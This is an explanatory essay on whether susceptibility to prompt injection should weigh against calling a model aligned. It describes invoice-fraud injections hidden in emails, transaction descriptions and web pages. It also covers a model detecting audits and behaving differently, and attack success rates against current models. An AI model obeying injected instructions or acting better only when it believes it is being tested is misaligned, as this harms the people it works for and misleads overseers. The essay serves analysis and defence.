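# Should vulnerability to hijacking count against a claim that a model is aligned?

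## What is hijacking, and what would it mean to certify a model as aligned?

Hijacking an AI model means using the inputs it processes to make it serve an attacker's aims, against the aims of the people it works for. The attacker only has to write something and wait for the model to read it, without breaking into the machine that runs the model or changing the model itself. Loosely, an AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it want, though researchers have stricter, competing definitions. Many current models behave well when nobody tries to manipulate them, but outsiders who try sometimes succeed. People disagree about whether such a model should be called aligned, and about whether anyone should certify it as aligned.

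A firm might use an AI assistant that reads its email and can pay invoices of up to 5,000 dollars. The assistant runs on a large language model, a system that continues text, and other software can carry out the model's output as commands. For months the assistant matches invoices to orders and pays them. Then a stranger posing as a supplier writes that the supplier's bank account has changed, and the assistant pays the next invoice into the stranger's account. It has never done this unprompted. Nobody at the firm requested or approved that payment, but the bank received a valid order from software with permission to send one.

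The case is hypothetical, but Arzu Abbasova works through nearly the same one in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. A very small business lets an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. Abbasova is concerned with who bears the loss. UK rules require refunds for payments that the payer did not authorise, and a separate scheme reimburses people whom a fraudster has tricked into authorising one. The agent's payment does not clearly fit either rule, because the owner authorised the agent in advance and the fraudster deceived the software rather than the owner.

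Attackers already send emails of this sort. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Financial controllers received fake invoices for about 88,000 dollars, which appeared to be forwarded by their own founders or chief executives and offered a discount that was about to expire. A person who opened the message saw ordinary invoice fraud, but it also contained an instruction in invisible characters that an email agent could read. Fraud aimed only at people also continues at great volume. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Microsoft found more than a million messages in one campaign that August, asking accounts departments for nearly 50,000 dollars.

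Attacks can also arrive by routes other than email. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company, found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026), Vissers and Van hamme describe a test on the assistant of Bunq, a Dutch online bank. The tester sent a customer two euro cents and wrote the attack into the description of the transfer. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read that description and could then present a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit if the threat looks serious, but the route they describe is an ordinary one, because any assistant that summarises records will read what strangers have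 written in them. Campaigns and demonstrations like these show that the attack is practical and that criminals think it worth trying, but controlled tests are needed to measure how often it works on current models.

### One stream of text

The invoice assistant begins each task with a block of text that contains the rules of the company that built it, then the firm's standing instructions (pay invoices that match an order, never more than 5,000 dollars), and then the email. The language model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. Some of the tokens it produces form a reply to a person, and others instruct the payment software. No separate mechanism sorts the incoming text into parts that may give commands and parts that may only supply information.

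Hijacking looks much like SQL injection, an older security problem. Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. If a carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. This can give an attacker access to the entire database. Because the two problems look alike, many engineers assumed they could be fixed in similar ways.

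The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against that assumption in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, grants there that prompt injection and SQL injection both pass off data as instructions. But a database engine carries out instructions and only stores or looks up data, so engineers can enforce the separation. With a parameterised query, the program fixes the command in advance and leaves blanks in it, and the engine treats whatever fills a blank as a value, even if it looks like a command. This protection holds for every possible input.

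A language model has no such built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers try to create one by training models to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in a document that resembles an instruction, marking which parts of the input are data, and running detectors over incoming text. David C objects that these methods all impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks. A model trained to respect the markers only tends to do so, which is weaker protection than a database engine that cannot ignore the separation. Filters for known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop the attack outright.

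This argument is about guarantees, so it leaves open how far training can lower the success rate of attacks. A model's tendency to resist them can still be strong. But the practical conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a sales page for a defence, also concedes that no complete technical solution currently exists.

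Instead of the SQL comparison, David C proposes another idea from computer security, the confused deputy. A deputy is a component with powers that an outsider lacks, and the outsider tricks it into using those powers for them. In the invoice case, the assistant can pay money out of the firm's account and the stranger cannot. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so whoever builds on one should plan for it to be confused. The worst case is then whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the tools that the model controls. For the firm, that means a stranger could issue payments of up to 5,000 dollars each, with no limit on how many.

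David C's preferred remedy follows from this. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party may do. A stranger may not order payments, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to order them either. The rule is sound, but it would stop the assistant from doing much of what the firm bought it for, which was to read and pay invoices, because most invoices come from outsiders.

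The single stream only partly explains the invoice case, because the stranger's email need not contain a command. The stranger may simply lie that the account has changed, and an assistant has to accept claims of that kind from emails all day. Even if engineers could perfectly separate instructions from data, the assistant would still read, as data, that the supplier has a new account, and it might believe it. Human clerks make this mistake too, and the senders of Microsoft's million emails evidently hoped they would. A hijacked model may therefore have obeyed a stranger or merely believed one, and obeying looks more like a failure of loyalty than believing does.

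### Injection, jailbreaks and doctored images

Prompt injection is hijacking by instructions or false claims placed in content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a search result. David C's definition is narrower, covering only text that the system ends up treating as an instruction. The wider definition suits the invoice fraud, where the hidden command and the plain lie lead to the same wrong payment. The NCSC calls an injection "indirect" when an attacker without direct access to the system plants text that it will later process, while Sublime Security reserves "indirect" for text meant to fool an email filter into passing a malicious message.

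To distinguish prompt injection from related attacks, we need the concept of a principal, a party whose instructions the model is meant to follow. The invoice assistant's principals are the developer that trained the model, the firm that deployed it, and the employee who uses it daily, but not the stranger who writes in.

A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance by getting it to help with a weapon when the developer has forbidden this. The user and the developer are both principals of the model, and no third party is turning the model against the user. If the jailbreak succeeds, the model does what the user asked, against the developer's wishes. If a user instead pastes in a stranger's document without noticing the instructions inside it, the user is the victim of an injection.

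Attackers can also manipulate images or sensor data, for example by altering a road sign so that a model misreads it. The attack need not involve language, and the system may not be built to follow instructions at all. This resembles the lie about the bank account, except that it works on perception. If the altered image contains written words that a language model then follows, the attack is prompt injection.

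| | Who attacks | Whom the attacker deceives | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An outsider who can place text where the model will read it | The model, and through it the principals who rely on it | Usually the user or the business that deployed the model |
| Jailbreak | The user | The model; the user knows what is going on | Usually third parties, and the developer whose rules the user broke |
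| Manipulated images or sensor data | An outsider who can alter what a camera or sensor picks up | The model, about the state of the world | The operator and people nearby |

The last column matters for certification. A company that buys an invoice assistant has much more reason to worry about what a fraudster's message could make the assistant do than about its own bookkeeper jailbreaking it into writing malware. A public authority worried about weapons would have the opposite priorities, so a single figure for "resistance to attack" would not be useful to either of them.

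### What could serve as a certificate

Ordinary commercial certificates depend on people outside the company being examined. The website The State of AI uses the example of SOC 2, a report that businesses routinely demand from suppliers who handle their data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. A licensed accounting firm with no stake in the result does the audit, and its peers review the firm. The report tells the buyer the audit's scope, period and procedures, and any exceptions the auditor found. For ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard on information security, a national body accredits the organisations that may issue the certificate.

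No organisation appears to issue anything comparable for alignment. Some schemes audit the companies that make models, but not the models' alignment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* has auditors examine policies on how often audits happen, confirm who is responsible for overseeing the model, and verify that the provider kept records of earlier audits and acted on them. A provider could pass these checks without anyone finding out how its model handles an email from a stranger.

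Several proposals made in 2026 come closer to certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out "AI Assurance Levels", a scale meant to standardise what conclusions an audit can support. The first level is a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Such audits still require, among other things, credible oversight of auditors, many more auditors, and clear rules on liability. In the same month, Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that presses for outside audits of the leading laboratories, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill and not a law, includes independent evaluation in its full title. Its test is whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits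 to outweigh it, not whether the model is aligned.

Until one of these matures, the closest substitutes are the developers' own publications. A developer publishes a system card alongside a new model to describe what the model can do, how it behaved in tests, what safeguards surround it and why the developer decided to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which appear on their own schedule and assess the overall danger posed by all its models. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment is structured like an argument for a certificate. It makes eight numbered claims in support of an overall rating, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Prompt injection does not appear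 in the heading of any of the eight claims.

In the September card Anthropic lowered its confidence and changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its willingness to report a worse rating counts in favour of the process, but the process lacks the independence of a SOC 2 report. Anthropic ran most of the tests for that card in-house, chose the criteria and interpreted the results itself. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the card for the next models, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but describes the way Anthropic updates its risk categories from one model to the next as "a function of vibes". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the safety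 frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who decides.

Outsiders sometimes read the argument before or after publication. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which found "very low, but not fully negligible" risk, alongside an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, now includes the aim of submitting risk reports to credible external reviewers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined one part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. An unfavourable review like this informs the public, but there is no certificate to withdraw.

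Unlike a set of accounts, a model may recognise that it is being audited and behave well for that reason. This makes it harder to generalise from good behaviour in an audit to behaviour in deployment. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses a figure from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts from one behavioural audit, analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The share was 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic disclosed the figure, but cheema objects that the company offered little estimate of how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test.

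### Three claims in one sentence

If a salesman tells the firm that the model inside the invoice assistant is aligned, he might be claiming that the model means well. This is close to what researchers call intent alignment, which means that an AI is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. The evidence for it comes mainly from default behaviour, what the model does when nobody is trying to manipulate it. On that evidence the invoice assistant looks good, because it had paid the right people for months. Even when it made the fraudulent payment, it may have been trying to pay the supplier and sent the money to the wrong account. If the email contained a hidden command and the assistant carried it out, it is harder to say that the assistant was trying to do what the firm wanted, and whether that description still applies depends on the definition used.

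He might instead be claiming that the model behaves well under attack. This is a claim about robustness, and it means little without a threat model, a statement of which attackers it covers and what access, skill and effort they bring. Nobody can truthfully promise good behaviour against every attacker. The invoice assistant failed against an attacker who had no inside access and sent one email, so the claim is false under any threat model that would be useful to this firm.

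The firm most likely takes the certification to mean that the assistant is safe to deploy. That is a claim about the whole system, and the model is only one part of it. If the same model had a payment tool that accepted only bank details an employee had checked, the stranger's email would achieve very little, even though the model would be just as easy to hijack. RUSI's commentary makes a similar legal distinction between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified details and wider discretion to choose who receives the money. Anthropic's releases show how much deployment can vary for the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that define a model, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and restricts direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, to vetted customers.

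Developers already largely separate claims about alignment from claims about resistance to hijacking. In the September card, Anthropic covers prompt injection in a chapter on agentic safety and gives alignment its own chapter. When Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date in July 2026, it meant the model's scores on an automated behavioural audit, and it reported resistance to injection under a different heading. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has used the same phrase about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also lists resistance to injection as a finding separate from the company's alignment evaluations.

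How companies organise their reports does not settle what "aligned" ought to mean, and the line they draw between alignment and security is not clean. Anthropic's alignment assessment for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Taking a stranger's word that a bank account has changed is much the same weakness, but the report would treat it as a security matter. The overall rating does not help the firm using the model either, because it concerns catastrophe. A model could misdirect 5,000 dollars every week and still be rated "low".

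## Does the definition of "aligned" settle the question?

Researchers and developers have given "aligned" several fairly exact meanings, and the invoice assistant counts as aligned under some of them but not others. Under several of these definitions, the verdict also depends on whether the stranger lied in the email about the supplier's account or hid a command in it to pay a different one, even though the money ends up in the same place either way.

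### What the assistant was trying to do

The term intent alignment comes from a deliberately narrow definition that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018. Under this definition, an AI is aligned with an operator (a principal, in the terms used here) if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano meant this as a statement about the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. He compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as they can to do what their employer wants. That assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about the employer's tastes, and still be aligned. Learning more would make them better at the job without making them more aligned.

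The phrase "what the operator wants" is ambiguous, and Christiano clarifies it with two terms from philosophy. Suppose an AI goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. On the *de re* (about the thing) reading, the phrase means what the operator in fact wants, which is oranges, so the AI is not trying to do what the operator wants. On the *de dicto* (about what is said) reading, the phrase describes the AI's aim as the AI itself would put it, which is "get whatever my operator wants". Buying apples is only its mistaken idea of how to do that. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so the AI is aligned.

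The lie about the bank account has the same structure. The assistant is trying to pay the supplier, as the firm wants, but is wrong about which account belongs to the supplier. On Christiano's definition, it is aligned and has made an error. Failing to check the account doesn't by itself make it misaligned, because the definition also allows for mistakes about when to ask. Christiano does expect an aligned AI to try to find out what its operator wants, and to decide whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. An assistant that sends 5,000 dollars to a new account without asking anyone has probably weighed these badly.

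The hidden command is harder, because an assistant might obey it for either of two reasons. It might mistake the text for an instruction from the firm, in which case it is still trying to do what the firm wants. Or it might carry out any instructions in its input, whoever wrote them. An assistant of the second kind would look loyal for months, until someone other than the firm gave it instructions. If the second explanation is right, the assistant was never trying to do what the firm wants. Its aim was closer to following whatever instructions it read, so it was not aligned even while it was paying the right people.

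The firm's payment records fit both explanations, and the definition is little help in choosing between them. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system. He also suggested that if an assistant is not capable enough to recognise its operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. A language model that receives the firm's words and the stranger's in one stream, with nothing built in to separate them, may be close to that situation on some inputs.

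Calling a model "aligned" in this sense was never meant to imply that it is safe. An early critic complained that the definition made urgent problems, including defending people's values against manipulation by other AIs, sound less important by treating them as problems of competence rather than alignment. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle research priorities, but thought it helped to discuss the problems separately.

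Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, tried to make the relation between motive and competence explicit in a set of linked definitions. An agent is *impact aligned* if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Its *behavioural objective* is what it appears to be optimising for, or more formally the goal that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. It is *intent aligned* if the best possible pursuit of that objective would be impact aligned, which roughly means that it would do nothing bad if it never made mistakes. And it is *capability robust* if it performs well on its objective even in situations unlike those it was trained on. Hubinger then connects them:

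intent alignment ∧ capability robustness → impact alignment

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means that if both conditions on the left hold, the one on the right does too. So an agent that is not impact aligned must lack at least one of the other two properties. The invoice assistant made a payment that anyone at the firm would judge bad, so it is not impact aligned, whichever attack caused the payment. The formula does not show which of the other two properties the assistant lacks.

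To tell whether the assistant is intent aligned, somebody has to infer its behavioural objective, which means deciding which of its payments were mistakes. If the fraudulent payment was a mistake, the objective is something like "pay the firm's suppliers". Perfect pursuit of that objective would be harmless, so the assistant is intent aligned but not capability robust. If the payment was a true sample of what the assistant does, the objective is more like "carry out any instruction in the inbox", and the assistant is not intent aligned, because perfect pursuit of that objective would be a disaster for the firm. Hubinger's scheme therefore keeps the difficulty in Christiano's definition but moves it to the step of inferring the objective.

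Capability robustness has its own problem, because it is unclear what counts as performing "well" off-distribution (on inputs unlike the training data) or what assumptions this depends on. A reader who raised this when reviewing the definitions cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. They imply that an agent cannot do too well in unfamiliar situations unless something limits what those situations can be. The reviewer guessed that Hubinger meant an agent that keeps learning during deployment, or one that detects situations it can't handle and fails gracefully.

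Hijacking makes this gap more serious because an attacker can study the assistant and then deliberately choose an unfamiliar input. Performing "well" might mean ignoring one clumsy malicious email, or ignoring every malicious email that anyone could write, which no current model can be guaranteed to do. A threat model would fill the gap, but Hubinger's definitions do not include one. Without one, there is no fact about whether the invoice assistant is capability robust.

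Impact alignment depends heavily on what the agent can do, so the firm could change that verdict by restricting the payment tool without changing the model.

### Reasons inside the model and facts outside it

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. They sort harms mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intent:

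- **Misuse:** the user deliberately instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

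The paper is mostly about harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, but its four groups are meant to apply to AI harms in general. It also warns that the groups overlap and do not cover everything.

None of the four definitions mentions injected instructions, so we have to infer where they belong. They aren't a structural risk, because a better control on one assistant would have stopped the payment. Misuse fits awkwardly, because it requires the user to be the adversary, and the user here is the victim. One could stretch the definition, since Shah and colleagues interpret "use" broadly and compare their term to an older notion of malicious use that includes compromising an AI system to harm somebody else. The stranger did this, though it would be odd to call a fraudster who sent one email the assistant's user.

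That leaves misalignment and mistakes, which differ in whether the system "knew". Shah and colleagues replace this with a more precise test. A system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. It counts if researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to detect it, even if the model cannot put it into words. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the outside world. In their example, an AI makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who has not mentioned being at a funeral. The AI had no way to know, so the joke is a mistake.

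The lie about the bank account seems similar to the funeral joke. If nothing in the email or the firm's records reveals the fraud, the model makes the payment because it is mistaken about who owns the account. The case would be less clear if the email came from a misspelt address and a probe showed that the model had registered the misspelling, because the relevant reason would then be represented inside the model, even if the model never mentioned it.

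With the hidden command, the input usually does contain the important fact that the text arrived in an email and did not come from the firm. If a probe can recover that fact from the activations, the harm has an intrinsic cause: some part of the model responds to orders regardless of who wrote them. Shah and colleagues treat sycophancy the same way. They cite an experiment in which a model's evaluation of an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80 per cent of the time. One explanation they offer is that part of the model infers what the user feels and this affects the answer. They class it as misalignment, although nobody would say the model was plotting. By the same reasoning, obeying a stranger's order because it looks like an order is misaligned behaviour. It would be a mistake instead only if the attacker had disguised the source so well that the model held no trace of it.

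This reading is an inference from Shah and colleagues' definitions, and it fits poorly with their short gloss on misalignment, "the AI is an adversary", because the adversary in the invoice case is the stranger. But they say explicitly that they mean the category to be broad and to include instinctive biases.

This has two consequences for anyone certifying a model. First, Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the scope of their paper because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle harms that involve no adversary. That expectation doesn't apply to a hijacking, even if it is called a mistake, because there is an adversary, who can repeat whatever worked. Second, they hold that examiners can assess misalignment, for a given input, by looking at the model alone, but must also look at the deployment to assess mistakes and misuse. So a laboratory could in principle examine how a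 model responds to hidden commands before anyone buys it, but whether the lie would deceive the model depends partly on which supplier records the firm lets it see.

### Judging conduct instead of motive

Other definitions leave motive out. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, for instance, a 2025 paper, treats successful prompt injections as failures of value alignment. The most exact definition of this kind comes from Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, who score individual actions. Suppose an agent takes an action *a* for a user whose true intent is *i* and who has granted the agent authority *A*. Li and Zhao define three properties, each of which either holds or does not:

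- **Competence, C(a),** holds if the action accomplishes *i*, the thing the user really wanted.
- **Restraint, R(a),** holds if the authority that the action exercises lies within *A*. An agent that was given the run of one folder and uses a tool that reaches the whole account fails here, even if nothing goes wrong.
- **Resistance, B(a),** holds if the action does not obey adversarial control, which may be a malicious request or an instruction injected through an untrusted channel.

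An action has "action alignment" if all three hold:

S*(a) = C(a) ∧ R(a) ∧ B(a)

When the assistant obeys the hidden command, it fails on resistance, and also on competence because the supplier has not been paid. Whether it fails on restraint depends on how the firm worded its instructions. The payment is within the assistant's authority if the firm authorised it to pay any invoice that matches an order and does not exceed 5,000 dollars, but not if the firm authorised payments only to accounts already on file. The action is not aligned under either wording, because failing on one of the three is enough to rule that out.

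The lie leads to the same overall verdict for a different reason. The assistant obeyed nobody's command, so resistance arguably holds, but competence fails. Competence would also fail if the real supplier had mistyped its own account number. Li and Zhao's formula therefore covers much more than hijacking, and a bad score alone is not evidence of an attack. The formula can also detect a hijacking that does no damage. If the hidden text had only told the assistant to mark the invoice as urgent, and the assistant had done so and then paid the right account, competence and restraint would hold but resistance would fail. An assistant cannot pass by refusing to pay anything, because it would fail competence every time.

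Li and Zhao chose the name "action alignment" to contrast with the usual alignment of a model's values and outputs. They define it as a property of an action in a particular deployment, and they argue that it has to be enforced outside the model. A salesman who called the model itself "action aligned" would be misusing the term. The assistant's payments passed for months before one failed, and someone still has to decide what failure rate, over which attacks, is acceptable.

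Developers set another standard when they write down how they want their models to behave. On this view, a model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as specified. OpenAI uses the word this way when it describes training its models to align to the principles of its Model Spec, which sets out their intended behaviour.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which plays the same role for Claude models, recognises three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs" rather than principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands it must follow. In an example close to the invoice case, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them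 when it decides what to do based on what its principals have told it. An email that orders a payment is therefore evidence that the sender wants money, and possibly evidence of attempted theft.

OpenAI reaches nearly the same rule by ranking instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction receives an authority level, which determines what the model should do when instructions conflict. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developers, users and overridable guidelines. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text come last and have no authority by default, so the model must treat instructions in them as information.

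A user can change that default, and OpenAI allows them to do so implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to respect the instructions in the project's README file. The model should then ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, but list no change to the rule on untrusted data.

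An assistant that obeys the hidden command breaches both specifications. One could argue that the firm delegated some authority to the invoices by asking the assistant to act on them, but the assistant should clearly ask before following an unexpected order to redirect money. The case of the lie is less clear, because neither developer forbids its models to believe what they read. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement about such content, for instance by trusting an established programming tool more than an unreliable website. OpenAI wants the model to consider how trustworthy a counterparty is and to take particular care over actions that are hard to reverse. An assistant that paid a new account without asking probably fell short of both specifications, but a good enough lie could deceive a model that did everything they require.

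OpenAI's list of risks bears directly on the question but does not clearly settle it. Under "Misaligned goals" it includes a model that a third party has misled, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a website. It puts slips such as a wrong medication dose under a separate heading, "Execution errors". But the "Misaligned goals" entry lists misalignment as one of three causes for pursuing the wrong objective, alongside misunderstanding the task and being misled by a third party. A hijacked model has the wrong goal during the attack, but OpenAI's wording does not imply that it was misaligned beforehand.

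Breaching a specification also doesn't, on its own, prove that a model is misaligned. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the document a north star. If any departure from the specification made a model misaligned, no model on sale would be aligned. Developers also write their own specifications, so a developer could make a hijackable model conform by deleting the rule it breaks.

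### Who is speaking

| Definition | If the email contains a lie | If the email contains a hidden command |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's intent alignment | Aligned, with an error about the account | Aligned if the assistant mistook the author; not aligned if the author made no difference |
| Hubinger's scheme | Not impact aligned; probably still intent aligned | Not impact aligned; intent aligned only if the payment counts as a mistake |
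| Misalignment, as Shah and colleagues define it | A mistake, unless the model had registered signs of fraud | Misaligned if the model had registered where the text came from; otherwise a mistake |
| Li and Zhao's action alignment | Not aligned: competence fails | Not aligned: competence and resistance fail |
| The developers' specifications | A breach if reasonable care would have led the assistant to ask | A breach |

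The hidden-command payment fails outright in the last two rows, because they concern what the assistant did. The verdicts in the other three rows depend, in similar ways, on whether the assistant failed to work out who was speaking or had that information and obeyed anyway.

A model cannot tell from the words alone whether a piece of text carries its principal's authority, so it has to judge from the context. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection attacks, points out that a sentence in a document may be a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but an attack under a different request. The dispute over "aligned" is largely about whether that judgement is a matter of motive or of competence.

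The argument for treating hijacking as a failure of competence is that anyone can be fooled about who is speaking. A clerk who pays out on a well-forged letter from the managing director has not become disloyal. A good enough forger could deceive any clerk, so if being deceived were disloyalty, no clerk would be loyal. Under Christiano's definition, gaining the knowledge and skill to spot more forgeries would not make the clerk more aligned.

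The argument for motive starts from the fact that "trying to do what the principal wants" refers to a particular party. Suppose a clerk pays anyone who writes "pay me", knowing that the letters come from strangers. It would be strange to call this clerk loyal but gullible, because nobody has deceived the clerk. A clerk who gives a stranger's orders the same weight as the firm's is not really working for the firm.

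Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different clerks. Judging who is speaking requires the skill to detect where an instruction came from. It also requires caring about the source once it is known, which is hard to separate from having a principal at all. A tester could distinguish the two by varying how well the attack hides its origin. An assistant that can correctly attribute a command to an outsider and carries it out anyway has a failure of motive, while one that obeys only when the attacker has convincingly imitated the firm or the developer has a failure of competence. The test is imperfect because a model's report about the source of a text may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so a probe of its activations would be better evidence than its answers.

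The definitions therefore do not settle the question without evidence about how a given model fails. A single attack success rate does not show this if it counts obvious commands from strangers together with expert forgeries.

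## How often can current models be hijacked, and do resistant models also behave better?

A single attempt to hijack one of the best current models almost always fails, but an attacker who can keep trying and adjust to the model often gets through. Anthropic reported both results for Claude Fable 5.1 in the September card. A single attempt from a bank of saved attacks worked about one time in a thousand. A program trained to attack made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded at least once in 38 of them.

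Both figures are based on the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends on which attacks the testers used, how many attempts they allowed, and which safeguards they left running. If a salesman quotes "one in a thousand" to the firm with the invoice assistant without these details, he leaves out most of what the firm needs to know. Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the September figures are detailed enough to show what causes such large differences.

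### Attacks saved from a competition

The saved attacks come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people try to hijack leading models. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the entries and kept 1,804 attacks that tended to work on many models. Its benchmark replays them in 37 scenarios that involve writing code, calling software tools or operating a computer through its graphical interface. An attack succeeds if the model takes a harmful action that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes helped create the benchmark.

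| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most others. Even for Fable 5.1, the rate varied by task. Within 15 attempts, it was 4.1 per cent when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3 per cent in coding and zero in tool use.

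Gray Swan ran the Claude models without safeguards designed for prompt injection, but left on Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content. When one of these filters is triggered, an older Claude model answers instead of the new one. This happened in 23 per cent of the runs for Fable 5.1, and in about half of its coding runs. It made little difference on this benchmark, where attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that the older model handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Gray Swan tested other developers' models as the public gets them, which may or may not have included extra safeguards, so the comparison between companies is rough.

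Anthropic defines resistance here as how rarely an attacker gets the model to follow an injected instruction. This covers the hidden command in the invoice case but not the lie about the supplier's new bank account, which contains no instruction. A model could therefore score very well and still treat the lie as true.

OpenAI's results also depend heavily on the route of the attack. In October, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model was 99.99 per cent robust to direct injection but 97.13 per cent robust to indirect injection, which arrives in outside content (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). In tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, direct attacks through the chat rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content worked more often (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026). The invoice assistant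 faces indirect attacks all day, so the 99.99 per cent figure is not relevant to the firm. OpenAI's percentages come from a different test than Gray Swan's, so comparing them is not a sound way to rank the two companies' models.

### Trying again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the failure of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

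1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

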